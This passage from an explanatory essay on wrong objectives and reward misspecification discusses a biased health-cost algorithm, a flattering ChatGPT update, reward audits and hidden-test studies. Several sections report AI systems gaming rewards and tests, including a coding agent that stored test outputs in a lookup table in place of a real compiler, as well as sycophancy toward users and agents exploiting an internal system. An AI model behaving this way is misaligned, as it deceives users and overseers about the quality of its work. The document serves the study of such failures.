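Suppose both patients go on to cost about $35,000. Then the predictions and the explanations were both right. But B has five chronic conditions and A has four, and B gets the same score only because B received less care. The amount beside "diagnoses" is how much the diagnoses add to the bill, not how ill they make the patient. Neither column includes race. A reader comparing the two columns might wonder about B's low bills, but a doctor looking at one patient would have no reason to.

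Checking the algorithm's accuracy would not have helped either, because as a predictor of cost it treated Black and White patients almost equally. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

#### Comparing the scores with illness

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health records, which contained diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. This happened because health systems spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of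 chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to see how much this mattered. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

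That simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a real algorithm has to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new algorithms on the same inputs and changed only the quantity to predict. For the top 3% of scores, the results were:

| Quantity the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
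| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The change from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target would achieve in practice than the simulated 46.5%.

The programmes are partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target on its face. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. A health system that aimed only to save money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost, and even that target selects considerably more Black patients than total cost does.

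#### Who could have known

The hospital's own health records already contained the evidence. Doctors' knowledge of their patients corrected very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. A doctor who sees that one patient is sicker than the score suggests can't tell from this that the scores are wrong for a whole group.

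The data covered 2013 to 2015, and the researchers submitted their paper in March 2019, so the fault lasted for years. Researchers had already known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. To find the fault, someone had to connect that fact with the algorithm's target and then obtain both the scores and the health records.

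The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI had far more checks in place when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

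The reward combined several signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An explanation within the objective would have been that a flattering reply is more likely to earn a thumbs-up. This would have been accurate, since users often like such replies.

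Unlike the vase robot's designer, OpenAI hadn't forgotten the concern. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company had a written statement of this part of the intended objective but no test of it in its release process, so the evidence it had before release was mixed:

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality on prepared datasets | Generally good, with no specific test for sycophancy |
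| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Judgement after long conversations with the model | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The user trial was much weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured approval, including the same kind of thumbs-up that the new signal rewarded. Like an explanation computed within the objective, it could show how well the model won approval but not whether approval was the right thing to train for.

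Only the expert testers had a separate standard, because they compared the model with their own sense of how it should behave. The published accounts differ over how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial had liked it.

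The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

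That count of about three days understates how long it took to find the fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The company kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before. Since March, chief executive Sam Altman had been receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not replace the default model with a less validating one until August.

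The people who complained in April could look at a whole conversation and judge whether the praise was deserved, which the trial's measurements did not capture. A user who is enjoying the praise may not ask whether it is deserved, which is one reason the ratings were high. The flattery was also easier to notice because it was so crude. A slightly subtler version might have kept its high ratings and drawn few complaints, as the March version largely did.

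### A reward that favoured goblins

A less serious fault took OpenAI longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", was meant to be playful. During training, a reward signal scored how well replies fitted this personality, but it also happened to give higher scores to replies with creature metaphors.

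If the model had been asked why a reply mentioned a goblin, a faithful explanation within its objective would have been that the goblin raised the reply's score for playfulness. Someone reading only that reply would have had no reason to object, since OpenAI had asked for playful language. The problem was that goblins appeared too often, as in Rachum and colleagues' example of a music service that repeats the same song too much.

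The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the model's launch, but OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

A few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response of all other responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

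That last comparison exposed the reward directly, but nobody thought of making it until users and employees found the goblins annoying. Running the same comparison for every word in the language would produce a long list of words that the reward favours, many of them simply playful, and someone would still have to decide which ones OpenAI didn't want.

Mentions of goblins also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred during training and that later training on the models' own outputs reinforced it. Explaining those replies by the Nerdy reward would have been wrong, because the habit had spread beyond what the reward covered. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

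### Faults that nobody reports

How long these faults took to find had little to do with how much harm they did. Users noticed the flattery within days, and the goblins attracted attention within months, while the health-care algorithm misjudged patients for years. People could see the flattery and the goblins on their own screens, but no patient or doctor could see the average number of illnesses at a given score.

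This makes published cases a poor sample of wrong objectives. Suppose designers have written 100 wrong objectives, of which 20 lead to behaviour that anyone would find absurd and 80 cause harm that shows only in statistics. If people discover 90% of the absurd cases and 5% of the others, they will report 18 absurd cases and 4 statistical ones. A reader of those 22 reports would conclude that wrong objectives usually lead to obviously absurd behaviour, although 80% of them do not.

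Someone must also be able and willing to publish a report. OpenAI published its own post about the CoastRunners boat, which is among the reports listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that companies usually keep algorithms like the one they studied private, so outside researchers rarely see what an algorithm is trying to predict. By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million Americans a year. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used ones by how accurately they predicted cost, so an algorithm that wrongly used cost as a measure of health need would have done well.

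Even a company that controls the whole system can miss what its agents are doing. Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed.

Faults that are easy to find also go unreported. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts typically design rewards by trial and error. A designer who sees an agent misbehave will usually change a number in the reward and retrain the agent without writing about it. Explanations may well have helped with some of these repairs, as the bar charts did with Juozapaitis and colleagues' spacecraft. The absence of explanations from the famous cases is therefore only weak evidence that explanations are useless for finding faults.

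We can't tell from case reports how many wrong objectives are still in use, or what kind of evidence would expose them. Experimenters can hold back a second reward that represents the intended objective and use it to estimate how many faults a method misses, but a hospital has no such reward. If nobody had compared the risk scores with the health records, the algorithm would have kept predicting costs accurately, and its wrong objective would not appear in any collection of failures.

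## Experiments that examine the reward function

An explanation of the reward function $R$ lets every reader compare all or part of it with what they want, as the vase's owner did. Whether they find a fault depends on how well they understand $R$ and how much they know about the task.

With the vase robot's three entries this takes seconds, but many rewards are neural networks that nobody wrote by hand.

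### Checking a written reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for rewards and applied them to 19 publications on training self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, time steps, discounting and conditions for ending a drive. The other nine papers did not contain enough information for the same checks, so Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from their authors.

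One check takes two drives that almost everybody would rank the same way and calculates which has the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven gave the higher total to the crash. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

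The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is an example. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a complete wreck, which a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress is enough to offset. A car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre drive scores about 501, even after a deduction for leaving its lane, while a parked car scores 0. The crash ends the drive, so the car misses the points for the remaining 500 metres, and a car that can arrive safely still scores higher. But a car that can't drive safely scores higher by setting off than by staying parked.

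#### The price of a crash

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues worked out how much successful driving makes up for one collision. One of the two, used to train a car to turn across an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for completing the turn. Knox and colleagues assumed that a turn covers about 20 metres and takes 4 seconds, and that a car that never moves reaches the 20-second time limit.

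| Outcome | Steps | Reward for time | Reward for the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car completes the turn | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| The car never moves | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The car crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Completing the turn is worth 1.8 more than not moving, and crashing is worth 9.1 less. About five successful turns therefore make up for one crash. Adding the 10 metres the car drives before it crashes gives the distance per collision:

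$$\frac{9.1}{1.8}\times 20\text{ m}+10\text{ m}\approx 111\text{ m}$$

Under this reward, a car that crashes every 111 metres scores the same as a car that stays put, so any car that crashes less often scores higher by driving.

The other reward sets the limit at about one kilometre per collision, the strictest of the nine. (The paper prints −515.71 as the total for a crash under this reward, but the formula gives about −2,342, and the published limit follows from −2,342.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than this limit allows.

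A designer could reply that a heavy penalty would teach an agent early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the agent improves. This would also put the proper size on record, where others could check it.

These checks are useful because nobody has to write down $R^*$ to apply them. People only need to know that parking is better than crashing, or roughly how often people crash. The same approach works on a single term of a reward. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes. A taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway then scores 0.5, the same as a service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second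 service, so they conclude that this measure of progress needs more work.

Another of their checks is whether the reward leaves out an outcome that matters. For example, a reward for progress that ignores the passengers' experience may produce a car that accelerates and brakes hard. The vase robot's reward needs this check. Knox and colleagues list things that matter in driving, from fuel to the effects on pedestrians, but somebody had to think of each item. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic methods.

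### Understanding a list of weights

Even a complete list of a reward function's terms and weights may not help its reader much. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that the list may be too long to keep in mind, that its features may mean nothing to people, and that a reader who understands every item may still be unable to predict what the robot will do. A designer could show only the most important features or combine several into one broader concept, or the robot could demonstrate the best and worst behaviour according to its reward. Sanneman and Shah expected lists to work better for simple tasks and demonstrations for complex ones, and proposed an experiment to test this.

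They also proposed ways to measure understanding. In one, a person picks the features that they think the robot uses and ranks them by weight. The score is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the person and the robot have in common, divided by the number that appear in either set. The vase robot has three features and three rankings (the goal outweighs a step, the goal outweighs the carpet, and a step outweighs the carpet). A resident who gets all six right but assumes that the robot also has a large penalty for breaking vases adds one feature and three rankings, and scores

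$$\frac{6}{10}=0.6$$

The measure identifies people who assume that a robot has sensible goals, as many participants who watched Ms. Pacman agents seem to have done. It does not test whether a resident who scores 1 then objects that the vase is missing.

### Rewards that a network has learned

Many agents train on a reward that a neural network has learned from people's choices or demonstrations, so there is no written list of what the agent is rewarded for. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue for inspecting such a network directly. If an agent trained on it behaves badly, the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. A goal may also be much simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a passenger in a strange city may know that a friend is driving to the airport without being able to predict each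 turn.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks to reproduce known rewards. In one small grid, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which stands in one of two corners. The trained network gave nearly the right reward for ordinary moves in this grid, but a saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the picture of the grid after a move. An agent that reaches the goal block covers it up, so the researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever the goal block was missing from that picture.

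To test the guess, they made pictures that would never occur in the game. When they removed the goal block, the network output nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. The network output nearly 0 when they put goal blocks in both corners and the agent on one of them, although the agent had succeeded.

This rule is clearly wrong, but it did surprisingly little harm. In a grid with two goals, agents trained on the network's output did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because the output was still slightly higher when the agent stood on a goal. The rule would fail badly in a grid with an object that makes all the goal blocks disappear, since the agent would head for that object.

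The same thing happened in Seaquest, a submarine game. The network mostly relied on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point, and its output became much noisier when Michaud and colleagues hid the display. Yet agents trained on this noisy output earned 540 points, 58% of what agents trained on the true reward earned with the display hidden. With the display visible, agents trained on the network's output earned 712 points, 41% of what the true reward produced. The saliency map revealed a feature that the reward shouldn't depend on, but it couldn't be used to predict whether this dependence would harm the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods can create a false sense of security, because they may miss a problem.

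Each hand-made picture tested a guess that somebody already had. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that generates comparisons automatically. It takes part of a path that an agent followed, searches for another path from the same starting point, and shows both with their average rewards. The search looks for pairs that are short, similar and realistic but have very different rewards. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer may guess that the reward discourages swerving.

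One experiment used a simulated burning building, in which an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network, standing in for a human viewer, was trained on 800 pairs of paths, described by 46 features the researchers had chosen. It then predicted the rewards of paths it hadn't seen. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. The predictions were much worse when the network was trained on randomly generated pairs.

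This does not show how much a person would learn. Few people would go through 800 pairs, but a person also knows things about fires that the network did not. Wehner and colleagues tested one learned reward in one environment, and that reward was erratic, often giving different values to situations that looked alike.

### Accepting or rejecting an explanation

If a viewer finds a fault, the agent could use the objection to correct its reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The examples never include a dog on its own. They fit four different rewards: stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The intended reward is for stopping for pedestrians or dogs, but the car may have learned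 any of the four.

A tester asks the car to explain its reward for a situation from the examples, such as a person walking two dogs. The car reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If "dogs" contributes almost nothing except in combination with a person, the tester can reject the explanation and predict that the car may not stop for a stray dog. The car then offers an explanation based on another of the possible rewards, and the tester picks the explanation closer to the right reasoning. The car discards the rewards that don't fit the tester's choices and repeats the process until a reward passes every test.

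This avoids some of the ambiguity that makes explanations built from Q-values fail. All four rewards may give the same total for every drive in the examples, but they compute it from different features, and the tester can see which features each reward uses.

Mahmud and colleagues tried the method on five simulated tasks in which the test situations differed from the training examples. The average rewards, measured by the true reward, were:

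| Task | No explanations | Explanations that show direction | Explanations that show only size | Policy for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

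The explanations in the third column include whether a feature raises or lowers the reward. The fourth column has saliency maps, which show only how strongly a feature affects the reward. In the task with dogs, the tester who saw saliency maps could confirm that dogs mattered but not that the car should avoid hitting them, and the resulting car did much worse than one trained without explanations.

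Adding more examples eventually stopped helping because the new ones came from the same situations as the earlier ones. The tester in these experiments always gave correct feedback, and the paper reports no human participants. A person unsure about a column of feature weights might pick the wrong explanation, and the car would then discard the right reward function.

In the lava task, no lava appears in the training examples, so an agent can learn a reward that ignores it. The explanation can still reveal this omission, but only because the description of each situation includes an entry for lava. The vase robot's descriptions would likewise need an entry for vases.

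### How few questions are enough

Mahmud and colleagues' tester examines one agent at length and helps to repair it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead seek a short set of questions that can be used to pass or fail any robot. By their strictest definition, a robot is aligned if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the tester's reward.

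They first assume that the robot always does what is best under its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Write $\Phi(a)$ for the expected amount of each feature that follows action $a$, and $w'$ for the robot's weights. The robot is sure to be aligned if

$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(a)-\Phi(b)\big)>0$$

whenever the tester's reward makes $a$ a best action and $b$ a worse one.

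For the vase robot, take the features in the order goal, steps, carpet and vase. The tester wants the long route, and the long route minus the short one is

$$(1,6,0,0)-(1,4,1,1)=(0,2,-1,-1)$$

The robot's weights are $(10,-1,-0.5,0)$, which give −2 + 0.5 + 0 = −1.5, so it fails. A robot with a vase penalty of only 2 gets −2 + 0.5 + 2 = 0.5 and passes. The tester doesn't have to decide the exact size of the penalty.

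Many such conditions are redundant, so the test can be very short. On a small island grid, Brown and colleagues needed two questions: whether the robot would rather go straight to the goal than wander over more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water. In theory, a tester who can build test environments and see the robot's whole policy in each needs only two environments to establish, to within a chosen tolerance, whether the robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and intended reward.

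A tester who can only watch what the robot does in given situations can never be certain, because the robot may choose differently next time.

Most people can't write down their reward as a set of weights, so for a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues inferred the tester's reward from answers to questions about which of two drives was better. When a simulated person answered 100 of these questions, one test was perfectly accurate using only six of them. In a small pilot with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

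These tests can be short only if the tester already knows what behavior to want. A designer who forgot about the vase would write a test with the short route as the correct answer, and the robot would pass. Inferring the reward from people's comparisons of drives or routes helps only if some of them include something like the vase.

### Reward models for language models

The reward used to train a language model often comes from a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Its faults can start in the preferences themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify a tendency to agree with users but doesn't create it. If people's comparisons favour agreement, the reward model learns to favour it too. An audit of the reward model could therefore catch the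 problem before the language model trains on its scores.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward is a rubric, a list of named behaviours with weights, so a person can read it. The experimenters had Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, compare answers using the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, then fitted the weights to Gemma's choices. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Preference labels record which answer won but not why, so the bias entered the reward without anyone intending it.

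A reader who knows the constitution can see the fault from that one line of the rubric alone. The experimenters then refitted the weights so that undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights, and the scores became less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The paper treats omissions from a rubric as a safeguard, since a reward is less able to learn a bias, such as gender discrimination, from information that the rubric leaves out. By the same logic, the reward can't learn to value something the rubric omits.

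Most reward models have no rubric, so auditors have to probe them from outside. *One Bias After Another* (2026) starts with questions on which a reward model scores the right answer highest, then adds an answer suggested by the user. If a wrong suggestion changes the ranking, the cause can't be that the model scored the right answer too low to begin with. The auditors' outside evidence is their knowledge of the right answer, which is easy to get for school mathematics but not for advice about a friendship.

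Another method needs less of a hypothesis. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every item in a model's vocabulary as a reply to a prompt and examines the highest and lowest scorers. Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma had different value biases. The difference persisted when the experimenters trained new reward models on identical preference data, so checking only that data would not have revealed it.

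*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes in words what a reward model favours. One preference it describes is for friendly, validating language that makes a reply feel responsive. OpenAI could have used a warning like that before the flattering ChatGPT update. But the developer of a companion app might read the same description and see nothing wrong, because it doesn't specify how much validation is too much.

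Finding a bias in a reward model doesn't guarantee that developers can fix it without side effects. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), existing methods for editing a reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push optimisation towards other biases associated with it. If developers stop a reward model from favouring long answers, for example, the language model may learn to earn reward by sounding confident or agreeing with the user. An audit that checked only length would miss the new bias, so developers need to re-examine the whole reward after each repair.

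### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An audit can correctly find nothing wrong with the reward and still miss a fault in the agent. The robot that learned to head for windows was trained on a reward with the right penalty for the vase. The reward's weights, $(10,-1,-0.5,-20)$, pass Brown and colleagues' test, and a resident who reads them will have no objection. Michaud and colleagues make the related point that interpreting policies remains important because optimisation is imperfect.

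A test's result can therefore depend on whether the tester queries the reward function or the robot. Brown and colleagues' test can also use the robot's own preferences between routes, and the window robot's answers might reflect what it learned to pursue rather than the reward it was trained on. Its answers would reveal this difference only if a question described a room where the goal and the window were in different places.

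## Experiments that test behaviour and inspect the network

Investigators can test where the window robot is heading by putting the goal and the window on different walls and watching where it goes. They can also score an agent on a measure that was not used in its training, or search its network for traces of what it learned. These methods don't rely on the agent's account of itself, but they all need someone who knows what the agent ought to do.

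### A measure held back from training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, evaluated trained agents with a true reward that they had not used in training. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Some weighted the right concerns wrongly, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road.

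They trained agents on these rewards with networks of different sizes. Larger networks generally earned more of the stated reward. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as a result, and with four of those five it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to join a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 100 km/h and merging would slow all 20 to 80. If the car merges, the average speed is 80. If it waits on the ramp for ever, the average is

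$$\frac{19\times 100+0}{20}=95$$

So an explanation within the objective would be that waiting is worth 95 and merging 80, which is correct. The passenger never gets home.

*Correlated Proxies* later measured the damage in this environment. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the stated and true rewards each have three terms with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and they differ only in the first, which is speed in one and commuting time in the other. The true rewards, in thousands, were:

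| Policy | True reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| A standard model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the stated reward | −57.38 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Replacing one term in the objective made the trained policy about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. This would have been hard to predict from watching ordinary drivers, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal driving.

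The second reward shows that the behaviour is wrong but not what the policy has learned to do instead, so Pan and colleagues had to look at the cars to find out. They also had to decide which reward was the true one. In the diabetes task, they took the point of view of a patient with little money, so the true reward was the cost of treatment and the faulty reward was a measure of health risk. *Correlated Proxies* uses an environment from the same work but reverses the roles, with health as the true objective and cost as the faulty one. A policy that spends a lot on insulin to keep a patient safe could fail the first test and pass the second.

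Pan and colleagues also tested detectors meant to recognise bad policies without the true reward. The detectors measured how far a policy's choices departed from those of a policy that people had already checked. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. A policy can depart from the checked one because it is better, so this distance is a poor substitute for knowing what the policy is meant to do.

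### Hidden scores for language models

Pan and colleagues studied small networks trained from scratch and expected reward hacking to get worse as developers used more computing power. Later experiments on language models have produced a less regular pattern.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. In one grid, a boat earns visible reward for stepping onto arrows, while a hidden score measures the intended task of completing laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 in visible reward but finished near 0 on the hidden score, where completing laps would have earned about 50. Before training, the models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap, so training on the visible reward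 created it.

An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another grid, a tile may shut the agent down, and the hidden score is high if the agent does not avoid shutdown. One untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 41, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect, and when it was shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

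For programming, the natural hidden score is a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden ones combine features that the instructions already require. Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and the agents differed only on the hidden ones. In the worst case, an agent that was asked to write a C compiler ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever program did better on the visible tests.

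Such blatant cheating was rare. A more typical program handled each database command correctly but failed when a query combined them, passing 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent may have been trying to build a working database and found it hard. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore doesn't treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as sufficient evidence of reward hacking, and has a monitor check whether the program copies answers from the tests. Like the commuting times, a hidden test can show that the work falls short of what somebody wanted, but finding out what the agent was doing requires reading the program.

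These studies disagree about the effect of capability. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between the two sets of tests, but larger tasks had bigger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models, and the kind of training made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time, while a version with added reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. These rates can't be pooled because they come from different tasks and definitions, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion from them about the effect of scale, which seems right.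 Pan and colleagues' expectation that bigger models would be worse has not held consistently, though their warning that an agent can improve on its stated reward while getting worse at its job is well supported.

### Moving the coin

A hidden score helps only if the agent behaves badly in a setting where someone measures its behaviour. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became very good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring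 the coin.

The percentage of levels in which an agent gets the moved coin can overstate how often it was pursuing the coin, because an agent heading for the end of the level will run into many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent used for comparison got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues trained one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. They also inspected the second network by showing it 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who knew that the agent was supposed to collect coins could see from these estimates alone that something had gone wrong.

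These estimates were highest just to the left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. But when the researchers changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall, it carried on to the right all 114 times it got there. A value-based explanation would have given the spot beside the wall as the best place to be, even though the agent ran straight past it. The value network had shown that the coin did not matter, but the researchers had to change the game to find out that the wall did not matter either.

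The stated reward in CoinRun was correct, so the experiment exposes a wrong learned goal rather than a wrong reward. The researchers could tell that the learned goal was wrong because they knew that the point of the game was to get the coin. The intended goal is less obvious in one of their mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which shows that it goes by colour rather than shape. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, and the reward is consistent with both because no gem or red line appeared in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the behaviour a failure only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines.

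The same method works on a robot whose reward is wrong. The vase robot takes the short route wherever the vase stands, so even someone who has never seen the reward can move the vase and learn that it doesn't affect the robot's choice. The resident still has to say that the vase should affect the choice.

### Easier games that agents cannot play

In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that make decisions using named relations between objects, which a person can read. This revealed that agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, a problem nobody had noticed even though researchers had used the game for years. The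 agents' performance falls if an experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves.

Importance maps, a less complete explanation, concealed the problem in a Pong agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the maps highlight the ball and both paddles. A viewer would conclude that the agent attends to everything that matters. The maps correctly show where the agent looks, but not that it uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues say that only a change to the game can expose this in agents whose policies are ordinary neural networks.

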